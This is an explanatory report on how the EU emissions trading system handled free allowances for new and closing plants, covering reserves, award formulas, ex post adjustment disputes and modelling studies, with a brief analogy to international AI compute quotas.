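# New entrant reserves and plant closure rules in emissions trading, and what they imply for compute quotas

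## How free emission allowances work, and why new and closing plants pose a problem

In emissions trading, a government limits the total quantity of a pollutant and lets polluters buy and sell the rights to emit it, called allowances. The European Union has run such a market for carbon dioxide, the EU emissions trading system (EU ETS), since January 2005. At the start, governments gave almost all of the allowances free to existing power stations and factories. They also had to decide how many to give plants that opened later and what to do with the allowances of plants that closed. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman found in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (2006) that all 25 member states set aside some allowances for new plants, in a new entrant reserve, and that most stopped giving free allowances to plants that closed, under a closure rule. Both rules make valuable allowances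 depend on a plant's existence, so both can affect whether a firm builds or closes a plant.

### Cap, allowance and surrender

This kind of market is usually called cap-and-trade. The government sets a cap on total emissions over a period and divides it into allowances. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the founding law of the EU ETS, defines an allowance as a right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, during a specified period. In EU law, a regulated plant or site is an "installation". Its operator reports the year's emissions, has the report verified by 31 March, and by 30 April surrenders one allowance for every tonne emitted in the preceding calendar year. The authorities then cancel those allowances.

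An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €40 for each tonne not covered in Phase I (2005–2007) and €100 from the start of Phase II (2008–2012). It still owes the missing allowances the following year, so it cannot simply treat the penalty as a fee for emitting more.

Anyone may hold and trade allowances between their issue and surrender. A firm that can cut a tonne of emissions for less than the market price of an allowance gains by making the cut and selling the allowance, while a firm whose cheapest cut costs more gains by buying one. The total stays at the cap whoever ends up with the allowances, and the cuts tend to happen where they cost least.

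### What it costs to use a free allowance

Suppose a coal-fired power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity. The fuel for that megawatt-hour costs €25 and the electricity sells for €40. The owner holds a free allowance for the tonne, and allowances trade at €20. If the station runs, the owner earns €15 and uses up the allowance. If it stands idle, the owner can sell the allowance for €20, so idling pays €5 more. If the owner had to buy the allowance instead, running would lose €5, so the station would still stand idle.

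The €20 is an opportunity cost, the income the owner gives up by using the allowance instead of selling it. Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues (2005), in *The Ten-Year Rule*, treat it as an ordinary cost of production, like labour, fuel and materials. Free allocation therefore does not hold down the price of electricity. In a competitive market, a generator needs the same price to make running worthwhile whether it bought its allowances or received them free, so its shareholders keep the value of the free allowances.

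Ellerman (2006), in *New Entrant and Closure Provisions*, wrote the short-run profit of such a firm as

profit = pq − C(q, r) − v(rq − a)

where p is the price of the product, q the output, r the emissions per unit of output, C the cost of producing q at that emission rate, v the price of an allowance and a the number of free allowances. If a is a fixed number, the gift adds the same sum, v times a, whatever the firm produces or emits, so it changes the firm's wealth but not its decisions on output or abatement. It does not change the decision to close either, provided that the owner keeps the allowances afterwards.

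This is the benchmark case in the economics of free allocation. Ellerman assumed that firms maximise profit and cannot influence prices, and he acknowledged that price regulation could change the result.

The same reasoning applies to a new plant that receives no free allowances and has to buy them. Gagelmann (2006), in *Innovation effects of tradable emission allowance schemes*, compared an old plant, whose construction cost was written off long ago, with a new and more efficient one. Without emissions trading, the need to recover its construction cost may keep the new plant out of the market. Trading raises the old plant's costs by more than the new plant's, because the old plant uses more allowances for the same output. If the gap is large enough, the old plant's owner earns more by shutting down and selling allowances to the new plant than by continuing to operate. The free allowances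 make the old plant's owner richer but don't stop the efficient plant from going ahead. Gagelmann confined this result to markets that work well, and noted that it can fail under conditions such as scarce capital or market power.

### The European system in 2005

The EU ETS began with about 11,400 installations in 25 member states, including power stations, refineries, steelworks, paper mills and plants making mineral products. Together they emitted roughly half of the Union's carbon dioxide. Ellerman put the value of the allowances at about $50 billion at 2006 prices, ten times the value of those in the American sulphur dioxide programme that the Europeans had used as their model.

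Governments, rather than a central body, set the European cap through national allocation plans, which stated each country's total for the period and who would receive how many allowances. Most governments split the total among sectors first and then among the installations in each sector. According to Agence Europe's *Greece and Commission finalise assessment of national allocation plans* (2005), for example, the Greek plan shared out 223.3 million allowances for 2005–2007 among 141 installations. The European Commission could reject a plan, and it focused on resisting totals that looked too generous and refusing ex post adjustment, meaning any change to an installation's allocation during the period in response to how the plant had operated. It approved the last of the 25 plans, the Greek one, in June 2005, almost six months after the market opened.

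The European Parliament and Council required governments to give away at least 95% of allowances in Phase I and at least 90% in Phase II. Governments went well beyond the minimum. Only Denmark, Ireland, Hungary and Lithuania planned any auctions for Phase I, and Buchner and colleagues calculated that these covered 0.13% of all allowances.

Nearly everywhere, an installation's share of free allowances depended on its recent emissions. Free allocation in proportion to a plant's past emissions or output is called grandfathering. Governments chose emissions for practical reasons. They had national statistics on energy use but few figures for individual plants, and they had to collect those quickly, largely from the firms themselves. Germany had wanted to use 1990 as the base year, which would have rewarded firms that had cut emissions since then, but nobody could reconstruct reliable plant-level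 data for that year. Most governments settled for an average over the latest few years.

The main alternative to basing allowances on a plant's past emissions was a benchmark, a standard number of allowances per unit of output or capacity. A plant that emits more than its rivals for the same output receives nothing extra under a benchmark. Many people recommended benchmarks, but few governments adopted them for existing plants, because factories that seem alike often make different things. For example, a tonne of finished steel rolls takes more energy to make than a tonne of slab. The Netherlands developed 120 benchmarks before it gave up the idea. Governments did use benchmarks for new plants, which had no past emissions.

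### Plants that open or close after the base years

Grandfathering gives listed plants free allowances based on their emissions in a set of past years. If a government uses average emissions in 2000–2002, a cement works that opens in 2006 gets nothing because it has no emissions in those years. One that closes in 2006 has a full record, so it keeps receiving allowances for as long as the government uses those years. Both outcomes are consistent with the benchmark case. A government must choose whether to accept or override them, and under the European design it had to choose again for each trading period.

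European law gave only partial guidance. The European Parliament and Council told governments to take into account "the need to provide access to allowances for new entrants", but did not say that access had to be free. A newcomer that can buy allowances on the market arguably has access already. Åhman and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had specified how or when a "new entrant" should become an "existing installation" with an ordinary claim to allowances.

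Moving the base years forward, a practice known as updating, would take account of plant openings and closures but weaken the incentive to cut emissions. If governments had based Phase II allowances on emissions in 2005–2007, the record would have included the works that opened in 2006 and started to drop the one that closed. But once firms expect updating, a tonne emitted today earns them allowances later, so cutting emissions reduces their future allocation. For that reason the European Commission, in *Further guidance on allocation plans for the 2008 to 2012 trading period* (2005), told governments not to use Phase I data for Phase II allocations. Updating also acts as a delayed closure rule for owners who know that a closed plant will eventually fall out of the base years.

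Old base years have the opposite problem. They don't affect current behaviour, but they describe the actual stock of plants less accurately each year, and the owners of plants that closed long ago keep receiving income from them. Åhman and colleagues illustrated the sums involved with a simple case in which the cost of each further cut in emissions rises linearly. If emissions fall by 5% from 100 units, the cuts cost 2.5 times the allowance price in total, while the remaining allowances are worth 95 times that price, or 38 times the cost of the cuts. They argued that compensation on this scale is hard to defend indefinitely, because the investments it compensates for lose their value as the plants age.

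### The American alternative

The United States had faced the same choice in 1990, when Congress created a cap-and-trade programme for power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Congress decided the allocation itself, giving existing units allowances based on their past fuel use and a benchmark of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel. The benchmark was easier to agree on than any European one because regulators had applied the same standard to new power plants since the 1970s.

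Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an existing unit keeps its allocation unchanged after it is taken out of commercial operation. A new unit, with narrow exceptions, receives no allocation but may obtain allowances from anyone who holds them. From 2000, allocations were capped at 8.90 million tons a year, so a new unit's emissions had to fit within that total. Congress also specified that an allowance is not a property right, and the government remained free to limit or withdraw it.

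These rules come close to the benchmark case of a fixed gift. An owner deciding whether to close a unit can ignore the allocation, since they receive it either way, and an investor in a new unit pays the full price of its emissions. Such a gift can also last a long time. When federal regulators finalised new rules for power plants in 2005, they still based sulphur dioxide allowances on the fuel that units had burned in 1985–1987, which Åhman and colleagues noted with some disapproval.

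Buchner and colleagues suggested that the Europeans departed from the American model because people saw carbon dioxide differently from sulphur dioxide. A power company can remove 90% or more of its sulphur dioxide with existing equipment, so a tight cap need not mean less electricity. Many Europeans believed that firms could cut carbon dioxide only by producing less. If emissions are an unavoidable part of useful production, it seems natural that whoever is producing now should hold the right to emit. Buchner and colleagues doubted that cutting carbon dioxide required producing less, but thought that the belief had shaped the politics.

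This is probably not the whole explanation. Ellerman noted some exceptions to the usual American treatment of new plants in a later programme for nitrogen oxides, which firms can also remove with existing equipment. In that programme, individual states, not Congress, decided the allocation. The exceptions suggest that it also matters who hands out the allowances, and that governments competing for investment are more inclined to make some provision for new plants.

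### Compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it can be measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Some proposals for governing AI would cap it internationally. Such a regime could divide the total into compute quotas, which are rights to own or use up to a given amount. If it based the first quotas on the compute that states and developers already held, it would raise the same two questions as emissions trading: what to give a state or developer that arrives later, and whether one that stops using its compute should keep its quota.

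## New entrant reserves: who counted as new and what they received

The EU ETS Directive defined which plants could draw on a new entrant reserve, but let governments decide how many allowances each plant would receive and what would happen if the reserve ran out.

### The legal definition

Under Article 3(h) of the 2003 Directive, a new entrant was an installation that obtained an emissions permit, or an update of its permit, after the government had notified the European Commission of its national allocation plan. An update counted only if the operator had extended the installation or changed its nature or functioning. The permit is the general permission to emit carbon dioxide that every installation in the system needs, and it is separate from the allowances.

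The definition therefore depended on the plant and the date of its permit, not on the owner. Matthes, Graichen and Repenning (2005), in *Environmental effectiveness and economic efficiency of the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme*, noted that it covered any newly built plant, whether the operator was an established company or new to the market. An existing utility counted as a new entrant with each power station it built, while a firm that entered the electricity business by buying an old station did not. Karsten Neuhoff and his co-authors suggested "new project allocation" as a more accurate name.

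An enlarged plant qualified as a new entrant because the extension required an updated permit, but only the extension counted as new. Poland, for example, gave such a plant enough allowances to cover the increase in its emissions. A replacement plant on the same site also qualified if it needed a new or updated permit. Some governments let its owner choose a transfer rule instead, which moved the old plant's allowances to the new one.

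The definition fit restarted plants badly. At least on the wording of the Directive, a plant that reopened after several years was not a new entrant if its operator had kept the permit. If the operator had given up the permit and obtained another, the same plant with the same equipment would have met the definition.

A power station under construction in 2004 was legally an existing installation if it received its permit before its government submitted the plan, even if it started up long afterwards. Åhman and colleagues described a new entrant as an installation that starts operating after the plan is submitted, which is accurate in most cases but not for these stations. They had no past emissions on which to base an allocation. Spain put some planned gas-fired stations on its main list of installations, and the Netherlands created a separate reserve for "known new entrants".

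### How governments set the size of the reserve

A reserve comes out of the cap, so each allowance in it is one fewer for existing plants. In the six countries Matthes and colleagues compared, the reserve ranged from 0.4% of all allowances in Poland to 9.3% in Italy. Germany set aside 3.0 million allowances a year out of 499 million, and the United Kingdom 15.1 million out of 245 million.

Gagelmann collected figures for all 25 member states. Denmark reserved 3%, Sweden 3.2%, France 1.7%, Latvia 11.5% and Malta 26.3%. Small countries tended to reserve larger shares, because one power station could use up everything a small country had set aside. Gagelmann's figures for Italy (16.7%) and Spain (3.6%) are about twice those of Matthes and colleagues, so the ranking of individual countries is less certain than the overall spread.

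In principle, a government would estimate how many new plants were coming and reserve enough allowances for them. The United Kingdom did roughly this, sector by sector, and added an amount for combined heat and power plants, which use the heat left over from generating electricity. Germany combined a list of known projects with a projection of unknown ones, and reserved 5 million allowances a year in the first draft of its plan but 3 million in the final version. Spain cut its reserve from 5.4 million to 3.0 million a year to give more to existing coal-fired plants. Owners of existing plants could lobby for a larger share, but many future plants had no owner yet to lobby for the reserve.

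The percentages also understate what some countries had available. Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom topped up their reserves with the allowances of plants that closed during the period. In countries with a transfer rule, such as Germany and Poland, many replacement plants did not need the reserve.

### How governments calculated an award

For a new power station, most governments used some version of the formula

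allowances per year = capacity × hours of operation × emissions per unit of electricity

Some countries then multiplied the result by a compliance factor below one, which reduced the award. A 400-megawatt coal-fired station in Germany that expected to run for 6,000 hours a year would generate 2,400 gigawatt-hours. The German benchmark for coal was 750 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour, and Germany applied no compliance factor to new plants, so the station would receive 1.8 million allowances a year, or 60% of the German reserve. A gas-fired station of the same size and running time would receive 876,000, because the benchmark for gas was 365 tonnes.

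The countries differed mainly in who supplied the figure for operating hours and whether the emission rate depended on the fuel. The table gives the rules for new power stations in the six countries that Matthes and colleagues studied.

| Country | Reserve as share of all allowances | Source of the output figure | Emission rate (tonnes per gigawatt-hour) | If the reserve ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
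| Germany | 0.6% | Operator's forecast | 365 for gas, 750 for coal | Government bought more |
| Italy | 9.3% | Standard hours by technology and fuel | 396 for combined-cycle gas, 913 for solid-fuel steam turbines | Government bought more |
| Netherlands | 2.6%, excluding known projects | Operator's forecast, up to the usage of similar plants | 403 for gas, 877 for coal | Plant had to buy |
| Poland | 0.4% | Operator's forecast | Plant's own expected rate, if it used the best available technology | Possible top-up from outside the trading sector |
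| Spain | 1.7% | Standard hours | Rate of the best available technology | Plant had to buy |
| United Kingdom | 6.2% | Standard hours by technology | 376 for combined-cycle plants, 595 for steam turbines, both assuming gas | Plant had to buy |

Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland gave a new coal-fired station far more allowances than a gas-fired one for the same electricity. Poland applied a compliance factor of 0.95 to coal and 1.0 to gas, but this barely narrowed the gap. The British government avoided giving firms an incentive to choose coal by calculating every award as if the plant burned natural gas.

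Governments defined "best available technology" differently. Some took their definition from EU reference documents and others from national law. Sweden decided case by case, while France used a more generous benchmark, close to the average emissions of existing and new plants combined.

Denmark, Finland, Austria and Italy based awards on a plant's capacity and a standard rate of use. Awards could still differ because Denmark and Finland assumed different rates of use, even though their electricity systems were closely linked. Sweden excluded all new energy plants except combined heat and power plants, and the government calculated their awards from a fuel mix that included a large share of renewables. New factories remained eligible.

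The Dutch rules also capped each award at the plant's own planned, realistic emissions. The benchmark was therefore a maximum, and a station that was cleaner than the benchmark received only the allowances it needed.

### Queues, top-ups and the German guarantee

Most reserves worked on a first-come, first-served basis. Once the allowances had gone, operators of later plants had to buy theirs on the market. This was risky for investors, because a power station takes years to build and they could not know how many allowances would be left when it was finished. The British regulator published the queue of plants and the amount remaining on its website. The Czech Republic and Hungary avoided a race by dividing their reserves into three annual parts and sharing each part proportionally among the plants that had started up in the preceding year.

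Germany and Italy promised free allowances to every eligible new plant. If the reserve ran out, the government would buy allowances on the market and give them away, so the small size of Germany's reserve did not limit what new plants could receive. This left the cap intact, because the allowances already existed, but it moved the risk of a shortfall from investors to taxpayers. At €20 an allowance, a second 400-megawatt coal station like the one above would have cost the German government up to €36 million a year.

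Countries also had different rules for unused allowances in their reserves. The United Kingdom planned to auction them, Italy could sell them to recover the cost of earlier purchases, and Germany did not plan to sell any.

Matthes and colleagues preferred the Dutch division between known and unknown projects. Developers of known projects could count on an allocation, and only developers of unknown ones had to queue. They recommended that governments publish the list of expected projects for comment, partly to prevent the reserve from shrinking in private bargaining. This would help most with large power stations, which are hard to plan in secret, and less with firms that had not announced a project when the government drew up the list.

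Germany went further than any other country in protecting new plants. It guaranteed a completely new installation its benchmark allocation for 14 years after the year it started up, with no compliance factor. If the owner used the transfer rule instead, the new plant received the old plant's allocation for four years and a further allocation for the next 14. A station that opened in 2006 would have kept its guarantee until 2020, through two later trading periods for which nobody had yet set a cap.

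The guarantee gave investors much more certainty than a three-year allocation. It also committed future governments, and because the guaranteed plants were exempt from any tightening of the cap, the owners of other plants would bear it. Åhman and colleagues doubted whether the guarantee could survive a revision of the Directive. In November 2006, before any such revision, the Commission refused to let Germany carry it into Phase II.

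### Exaggerated forecasts and the dispute over ex post adjustment

When governments relied on operators' forecasts, operators had a reason to forecast high output. Suppose the owner of the German coal station forecasts 7,000 hours a year but runs it for only 5,000. The station would receive 2.1 million allowances a year but need only about 1.5 million. At €20 each, the owner could sell the remaining 600,000 for €12 million a year. The owner could do this without lying, because an unbuilt plant's output is uncertain and the forecast could come from the top of the plausible range.

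Standard operating hours prevent this, although they give too much to plants that run less than the standard and too little to those that run more. The Dutch limit based on similar plants was a compromise. In Germany, the government would reduce a new plant's allocation afterwards if it produced less than its owner had projected.

The Commission prohibited ex post adjustment clauses in the plans of Germany, Austria, Luxembourg, Portugal and Belgium, and refused one in the Polish plan. Åhman and colleagues reported the Commission's view that operators would face uncertainty if authorities could take allowances back, which would harm investment and the market. For example, a firm that sold spare allowances in March might have to give allowances back in December.

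Ex post adjustment also faced an economic objection. It makes the number of free allowances, a in Ellerman's profit formula, depend on output. If the plant receives b allowances for each unit it produces, then a = bq and the cost of allowances becomes v(r − b)q. A plant whose emission rate r equals the benchmark b pays nothing for its emissions, however much it produces. If it cuts output, it loses as many free allowances as it no longer needs.

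Ex post adjustment removed the incentive for new plants with a fixed benchmark to produce less electricity. Their owners could still gain by emitting less per unit of electricity, because r would fall while b stayed the same. Matthes and colleagues concluded that the adjustment eliminates the carbon price for the plants concerned, which goes a little too far for these new plants. The Commission's ban on ex post adjustment preserved the incentive to produce less, but it left governments with no way to correct an inflated forecast until the next trading period.

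Germany challenged the ban, and on 7 November 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the part of the Commission's decision that imposed it (*Germany v Commission*, case T-374/04). The court ruled that the Directive did not prevent a government from reducing individual allocations during a trading period, and that the Commission had not justified its claim that the German adjustments would discriminate between operators. The judgment concerned what the law allowed and did not refute the economic objection. It came less than two months before Phase I ended, too late to affect most of the decisions the dispute was about.

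### The reserve since 2013

From Phase III, a single EU-wide reserve replaced the national ones. The amended Directive set it at 5% of all allowances for 2013–2020, or about 780 million. Of these, 300 million funded demonstration projects in carbon capture and renewable energy, which left about 480 million for new and enlarged plants. Those plants claimed less than half of the remainder. This differs from Phase I partly because most power stations could no longer apply and had to buy their allowances, so the reserve mainly served manufacturing.

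The award formula also became uniform. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, 54 benchmarks now determine free allocation, one for each product regardless of fuel, technology or location. In principle, a benchmark reflects the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of installations making that product. In Phase III, a new plant's award depended on its installed capacity and a standard rate of use, so a plant could no longer get extra allowances by submitting an optimistic sales forecast.

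Phase IV, which began in 2021, changed both the definition and the reserve. Only an installation with its first permit now qualifies as a new entrant, so enlarging an existing plant no longer counts. A new entrant's allocation depends on its actual output in its early years of operation. The authorities then adjust the allocation of any plant, old or new, when its average output over two years has risen or fallen by at least 15%. This is a form of ex post adjustment, which the Commission had tried to forbid in 2004.

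The new entrant reserve has become a general pool for changes in production. Growing plants receive extra allowances from it, and the allowances that shrinking plants lose go back into it. It started Phase IV with free allowances left over from Phase III and 200 million allowances from the market stability reserve, which holds surplus allowances. Up to 200 million allowances will return to the market stability reserve if they are still unused by 2030.

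New plants in some industries will soon have little to claim from the reserve, because the EU is phasing out free allocation for those industries as it introduces a carbon border levy. The levy, formally the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Under the current law, EU plants making these goods receive 97.5% of their normal free allocation in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and nothing from 2034. The same percentages apply to new plants, so a steelworks that opens in 2034 would get no free allowances however full the reserve was. Existing steelworks would get none either, which removes the difference in treatment that the reserve was meant to correct.

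That timetable may change. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed to continue free allocation beyond 2030 and to delay its end in the sectors under the border levy until 2038, according to *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (Xinhua, 2026). A new plant in those sectors could then receive free allowances for up to four more years. *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026) reported that companies would have to provide a decarbonisation plan before receiving 80% of their free allowances, and that such conditions had become the main point of friction between governments.

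Two narrower measures have moved faster. In June, member states approved updated benchmarks for free allocation, as Makuch (2026) reported in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*. In November, governments and the European Parliament agreed, subject to formal approval, on about 121 million additional free allowances for 2026–2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). These are for energy-intensive sectors whose allocation depends on the heat or fuel they use.

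The wider reform was still under negotiation in mid-November. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise text with further concessions to industry on free allowances, which environmental groups opposed.

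## How free allowances for new plants change the decision to build

Under the Phase I rules, a company received free allowances for a new plant only if it built the plant. The allowances were therefore part of the return on building, whereas the fixed allocation in the benchmark case affected no decision. Ellerman analyzed this difference by adding construction costs to his profit equation.

### The price at which a new plant breaks even

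In the short run, the owner of an existing plant expands output until the price of the product only just covers the extra production cost and the allowances that another unit uses up:

p = MC + vr

where MC is the cost of producing one more unit, not counting allowances, v the allowance price and r the emissions per unit of output. As before, the fixed allocation a plays no part.

An investor in a new plant has to recover the construction cost as well. Ellerman's long-run equation is

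expected profit = pq − C(q, r) − v(rq − a) − δzK

where K is the plant's capacity, z the construction cost per unit of capacity, and δ the share of that cost that the plant must earn each year to cover interest and depreciation. The prices p and v are now the averages that the investor expects over the life of the plant. Building is worthwhile if the expected price of the product reaches

p = MC + vr + δzk

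where k is the capacity needed for one more unit of yearly output. The allocation a has dropped out again, on the assumption that the firm receives it whether or not it builds.

New entrant awards break that assumption. If the government gives e allowances a year for each unit of capacity, the firm receives eK if it builds and nothing if it does not. The break-even price becomes

p = MC + vr + (δz − ve)k

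A new plant is worth building only if the expected price covers the cost of production, the full cost of the plant's allowances and the yearly cost of construction, minus the market value of the free allowances. The free allowances work like a yearly grant towards construction, and they make some plants profitable that would otherwise lose money.

The free allowances do not change vr, the cost of the allowances the plant uses. The government fixes the award in advance, so the owner gains nothing by emitting more and can still sell any allowances left over. Ellerman concluded that the awards do not weaken the incentive to cut emissions and that their only direct effect is to increase capacity beyond what is needed. He thought much of the political and academic debate had confused the effect on capacity with an effect on the incentive to cut emissions, because it is natural to assume that free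 allowances exempt a new plant from the carbon price.

His conclusion holds only if the award does not depend on how the investor designs the plant. Poland based awards on the plant's own expected emission rate, so a developer who chose a cleaner design could expect fewer allowances.

### A Danish gas-fired station

Denmark's allocation plan entitled a new power station to 1,710 allowances a year for each megawatt of capacity. This figure is based on an efficient gas-fired station running for 5,000 hours a year. At €20 an allowance, the allowances are worth €34,200 per megawatt each year.

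Ellerman compared this award with a yearly capital charge of €75,000 per megawatt and found that it covered "almost half" (46%). But his inputs, a construction cost of €600 per kilowatt and an annual rate of 15%, give a charge of €90,000. A charge of €75,000 would require a construction cost of €500 per kilowatt or an annual rate of 12.5%. At €90,000, the award covers 38% of the charge, which is still a large part.

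The slip does not affect how far the break-even price falls. Spread over 5,000 hours, the award lowers it by €6.84 per megawatt-hour. The station spends the same amount on allowances, because the Danish award matches its expected emissions. The investor can therefore decide whether to build as if carbon had no price. Once the station is running, though, its owner gives up €6.84 in allowances for every megawatt-hour generated, and will leave it idle whenever the electricity price does not cover both the fuel and the allowances.

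An award of free allowances is worth less to an investor than the same sum in cash at the start, because the allowances arrive year by year, their price may fall, and a later government may change the rules. Ellerman noted that the award would amount to a cash grant only if the owner could sell all the future allowances at once, which was generally impossible.

### What the extra capacity does to prices

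When free allowances make more plants profitable, firms keep building until the expected product price falls to the new break-even level. Ellerman left open how far investors would foresee that fall and hold back from building.

Demand for electricity hardly responds to price in the short run, so new power stations mostly displace older, costlier ones. He expected a small fall in the electricity price and a larger fall in what generators earn for keeping capacity on stand-by. Demand for allowances could rise or fall, because a new coal-fired station normally emits less than the old one it displaces but far more than a wind farm that goes unbuilt because it would receive no free allowances.

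He expected the awards to increase European output in industries that compete with plants outside the EU ETS, such as cement, and so to raise the demand for allowances and their price.

Ellerman compared these outcomes with those of a carbon market that had no such awards. A carbon market raises product prices compared with having none, and the awards offset part of that rise. He gave this as one of the main reasons governments offered them.

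Some evidence from firms suggests that free allowances do affect abatement. According to the OECD working paper *Permit allocation rules and investment incentives in emissions trading systems*, EU ETS firms with more free allowances cut their emissions less. This could be because firms with high abatement costs received more allowances. But in interviews, managers of firms with more free allowances also saw weaker incentives to cut emissions, and their firms did less low-carbon innovation.

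The interviews covered free allocation in general, not just awards to new plants, but the OECD paper's explanation does apply to new plants. In it, an investor has to meet a given demand with either a clean or a dirty technology and compares the total profit from each. If only the dirty technology comes with free allowances, they make it more attractive to the investor, even though the plant will face the full carbon price once it is running.

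### How fuel-specific benchmarks favour coal

Suppose a new coal-fired station and a new gas-fired one emit exactly what the German benchmarks allow, 0.75 and 0.365 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and run for as many hours as their owners forecast. If allowances cost €20 each, an investor deciding what to build would count the following carbon costs, after subtracting the value of any free allowances.

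| New plant | No award | Gas benchmark for all fossil-fuel plants | German fuel-specific benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | €15.00 per MWh | €7.70 per MWh | €0 |
| Gas | €7.30 per MWh | €0 | €0 |
| Wind | €0 | €0 | €0 |

With a single benchmark, coal still costs €7.70 more than gas, the same difference as with no award. The German benchmarks eliminate that difference. Both kinds of award also remove the advantage that the carbon price gives wind over gas. A government could restore that advantage by giving wind farms the same award, but EU rules allowed only fossil-fuel plants to receive allowances.

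These sums were large compared with the cost of a power station. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact of CO2 quota allocation to new entrants in the electricity market* (2007) put the value of ten years of free allowances at more than 60% of the capital cost of a new coal-fired plant in Germany, but less than 20% in Sweden. It assumed an allowance price of €20 and discounted future allowances at 10% a year. Gas and wind power cost almost the same over the life of a plant without free allowances, but the German allocation made both coal and gas cheaper than wind. The agency also warned that differences between countries could draw new stations away from the places that most needed them.

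Many writers, including Matthes and colleagues, saw this bias in the choice of technology as the main flaw of new entrant awards. Ellerman considered excess capacity a more fundamental problem, though he accepted that fuel-specific awards could lead to more carbon-intensive plants. The disagreement is partly about what counts as abatement. His equations describe an investor who adjusts the emission rate of a plant whose award is already settled, but under the German rules the choice between coal and gas also determines which award the investor receives.

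### A simulation of British power stations

Whether an award changes the choice of fuel depends on how close the alternatives are in cost. Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006), in *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions*, examined this with a model that finds the cheapest way to meet electricity demand by choosing which stations to build, run and retire. They assumed that Great Britain had no power links to its neighbours, that electricity demand did not respond to price, and that Britain was too small to affect the carbon price, which stayed at €20. Their baseline was auctioning, which leads to the same decisions as a one-off gift of allowances.

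In the runs with awards, every new station received allowances as if it would run 60% of the time. One version gave all stations 0.35 allowances per megawatt-hour, while the other gave coal-fired stations 0.75. The awards shrank steadily to zero by 2028. The table shows the results for 2005–2017 without a closure rule.

| Run | Average emissions (million tonnes) | Average baseload electricity price (€ per MWh) | Capacity retired (GW) |
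|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon price | 226 | 32.79 | 0.6 |
| Auctioning | 178 | 43.96 | 10.6 |
| New entrant awards, uniform or fuel-specific | 170 | 41.81 | 20.6 |
| Lasting fuel-specific awards and a high gas price | 241 | 45.26 | 13.0 |

Free allowances for new plants reduced emissions from 178 to 170 million tonnes. Investors built more gas-fired stations, nearly twice as much old capacity retired, and coal use fell by 14%. Uniform and fuel-specific awards had the same effects, because even the larger award for coal did not make a new coal-fired station worth building.

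The result reversed when Neuhoff and colleagues raised the assumed gas price above €4.9 per million British thermal units and kept the fuel-specific awards from shrinking over time. Investors then preferred coal, and emissions rose to 241 million tonnes, more than in the run with no carbon price.

This is weaker evidence against the awards than it looks. The published results include no auctioning run with the high gas price, so the increase of 71 million tonnes reflects both the higher gas price and the awards. At that gas price, investors might have built many coal plants even without free allowances. The comparison with the run that had no carbon price has the same flaw.

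A simpler model in the same paper, covering the long-run mix of stations, better isolates the effect of the award. As a uniform award grew, investors first replaced peaking plants, which run only when demand is highest, with more efficient gas-fired stations, and emissions fell. Once the award reached roughly €40 to €50 per kilowatt, no peaking plants were left to replace, so investors turned to coal and emissions rose. With fuel-specific awards, even a small award led investors to build coal plants.

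Neuhoff and colleagues concluded that fuel-specific awards push emissions above the auctioning level at any given carbon price, but their own result of 170 million tonnes contradicts this. An award that favours coal raises emissions only if it is large enough, at current fuel prices, to change what investors build. Neuhoff and colleagues also concluded, more cautiously, that governments would struggle to correct distortions by fine-tuning the rules, because a change in gas prices or in investors' expectations can reverse the outcome.

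The fixed carbon price also limits how far these figures apply to Europe as a whole. If many countries subsidise coal in this way, total emissions still cannot exceed the cap. Instead, the allowance price rises, making electricity more expensive, until firms have cut emissions enough elsewhere or coal is no longer attractive.

### Germany and the Nordic countries

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found a much stronger shift to coal when it modelled Germany, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden for 2006–2022. It assumed that governments would keep their Phase I rules, that investors would count on ten years of free allowances, and that no reserve would run out. It also assumed that Germany would phase out nuclear power, which created a large need for new power stations. The carbon price was again €20.

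With free allowances for new plants, investors built 60 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity instead of 32, 1 of gas instead of 17, and 2 of wind instead of 8. Total capacity was 6 gigawatts higher, which is the excess that Ellerman's model predicts, but the shift from gas and wind to coal was far larger.

Annual emissions in 2022 were 499 million tonnes with awards and 462 million without, a gap of 37 million that the agency rounded to 40 million. With no carbon price, emissions would have been 562 million tonnes. The awards therefore cancelled more than a third of the reduction the carbon price would have achieved without them.

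The agency's tables show an economic loss of €4.1 billion in present value, although its conclusions give the figure as almost €5 billion. The €4.1 billion is the net of much larger gains and losses. Electricity consumers gained €37.4 billion from lower prices, while producers lost €40.6 billion and grid owners lost €0.9 billion. Producers lost as a group despite receiving the free allowances, partly because the new stations drove down the price of electricity and partly because the agency assumed that every allowance for a new station would come out of the free allocation to other producers.

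About 97% of both the loss and the value of the awards arose in Germany, so the study is mainly evidence about the German rules. Those rules were unusually generous, and the study's assumption that reserves never run out fits Germany's guarantee better than it fits the rules in most other countries. Nobody can check the forecast for 2022 against what happened, because most power stations lost their free allowances in 2013.

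The loss rose with the carbon price, from €0.6 billion at €10 a tonne to €15.2 billion at €30, because a higher price makes each award more valuable. The agency then replaced the fixed price with a cap on emissions. Awards encouraged investors to build fossil-fuel stations, so the allowance price had to rise to keep emissions under the cap, which made the awards more valuable and encouraged more building. At about €40 a tonne, an award was worth more than the cost of building a station, and the model produced huge numbers of unneeded stations. The agency did not expect this to happen in practice. It thought that real investors would be more careful and that authorities might step in, and it noted that allowances from other sectors and credits from projects abroad would help to hold down the price.

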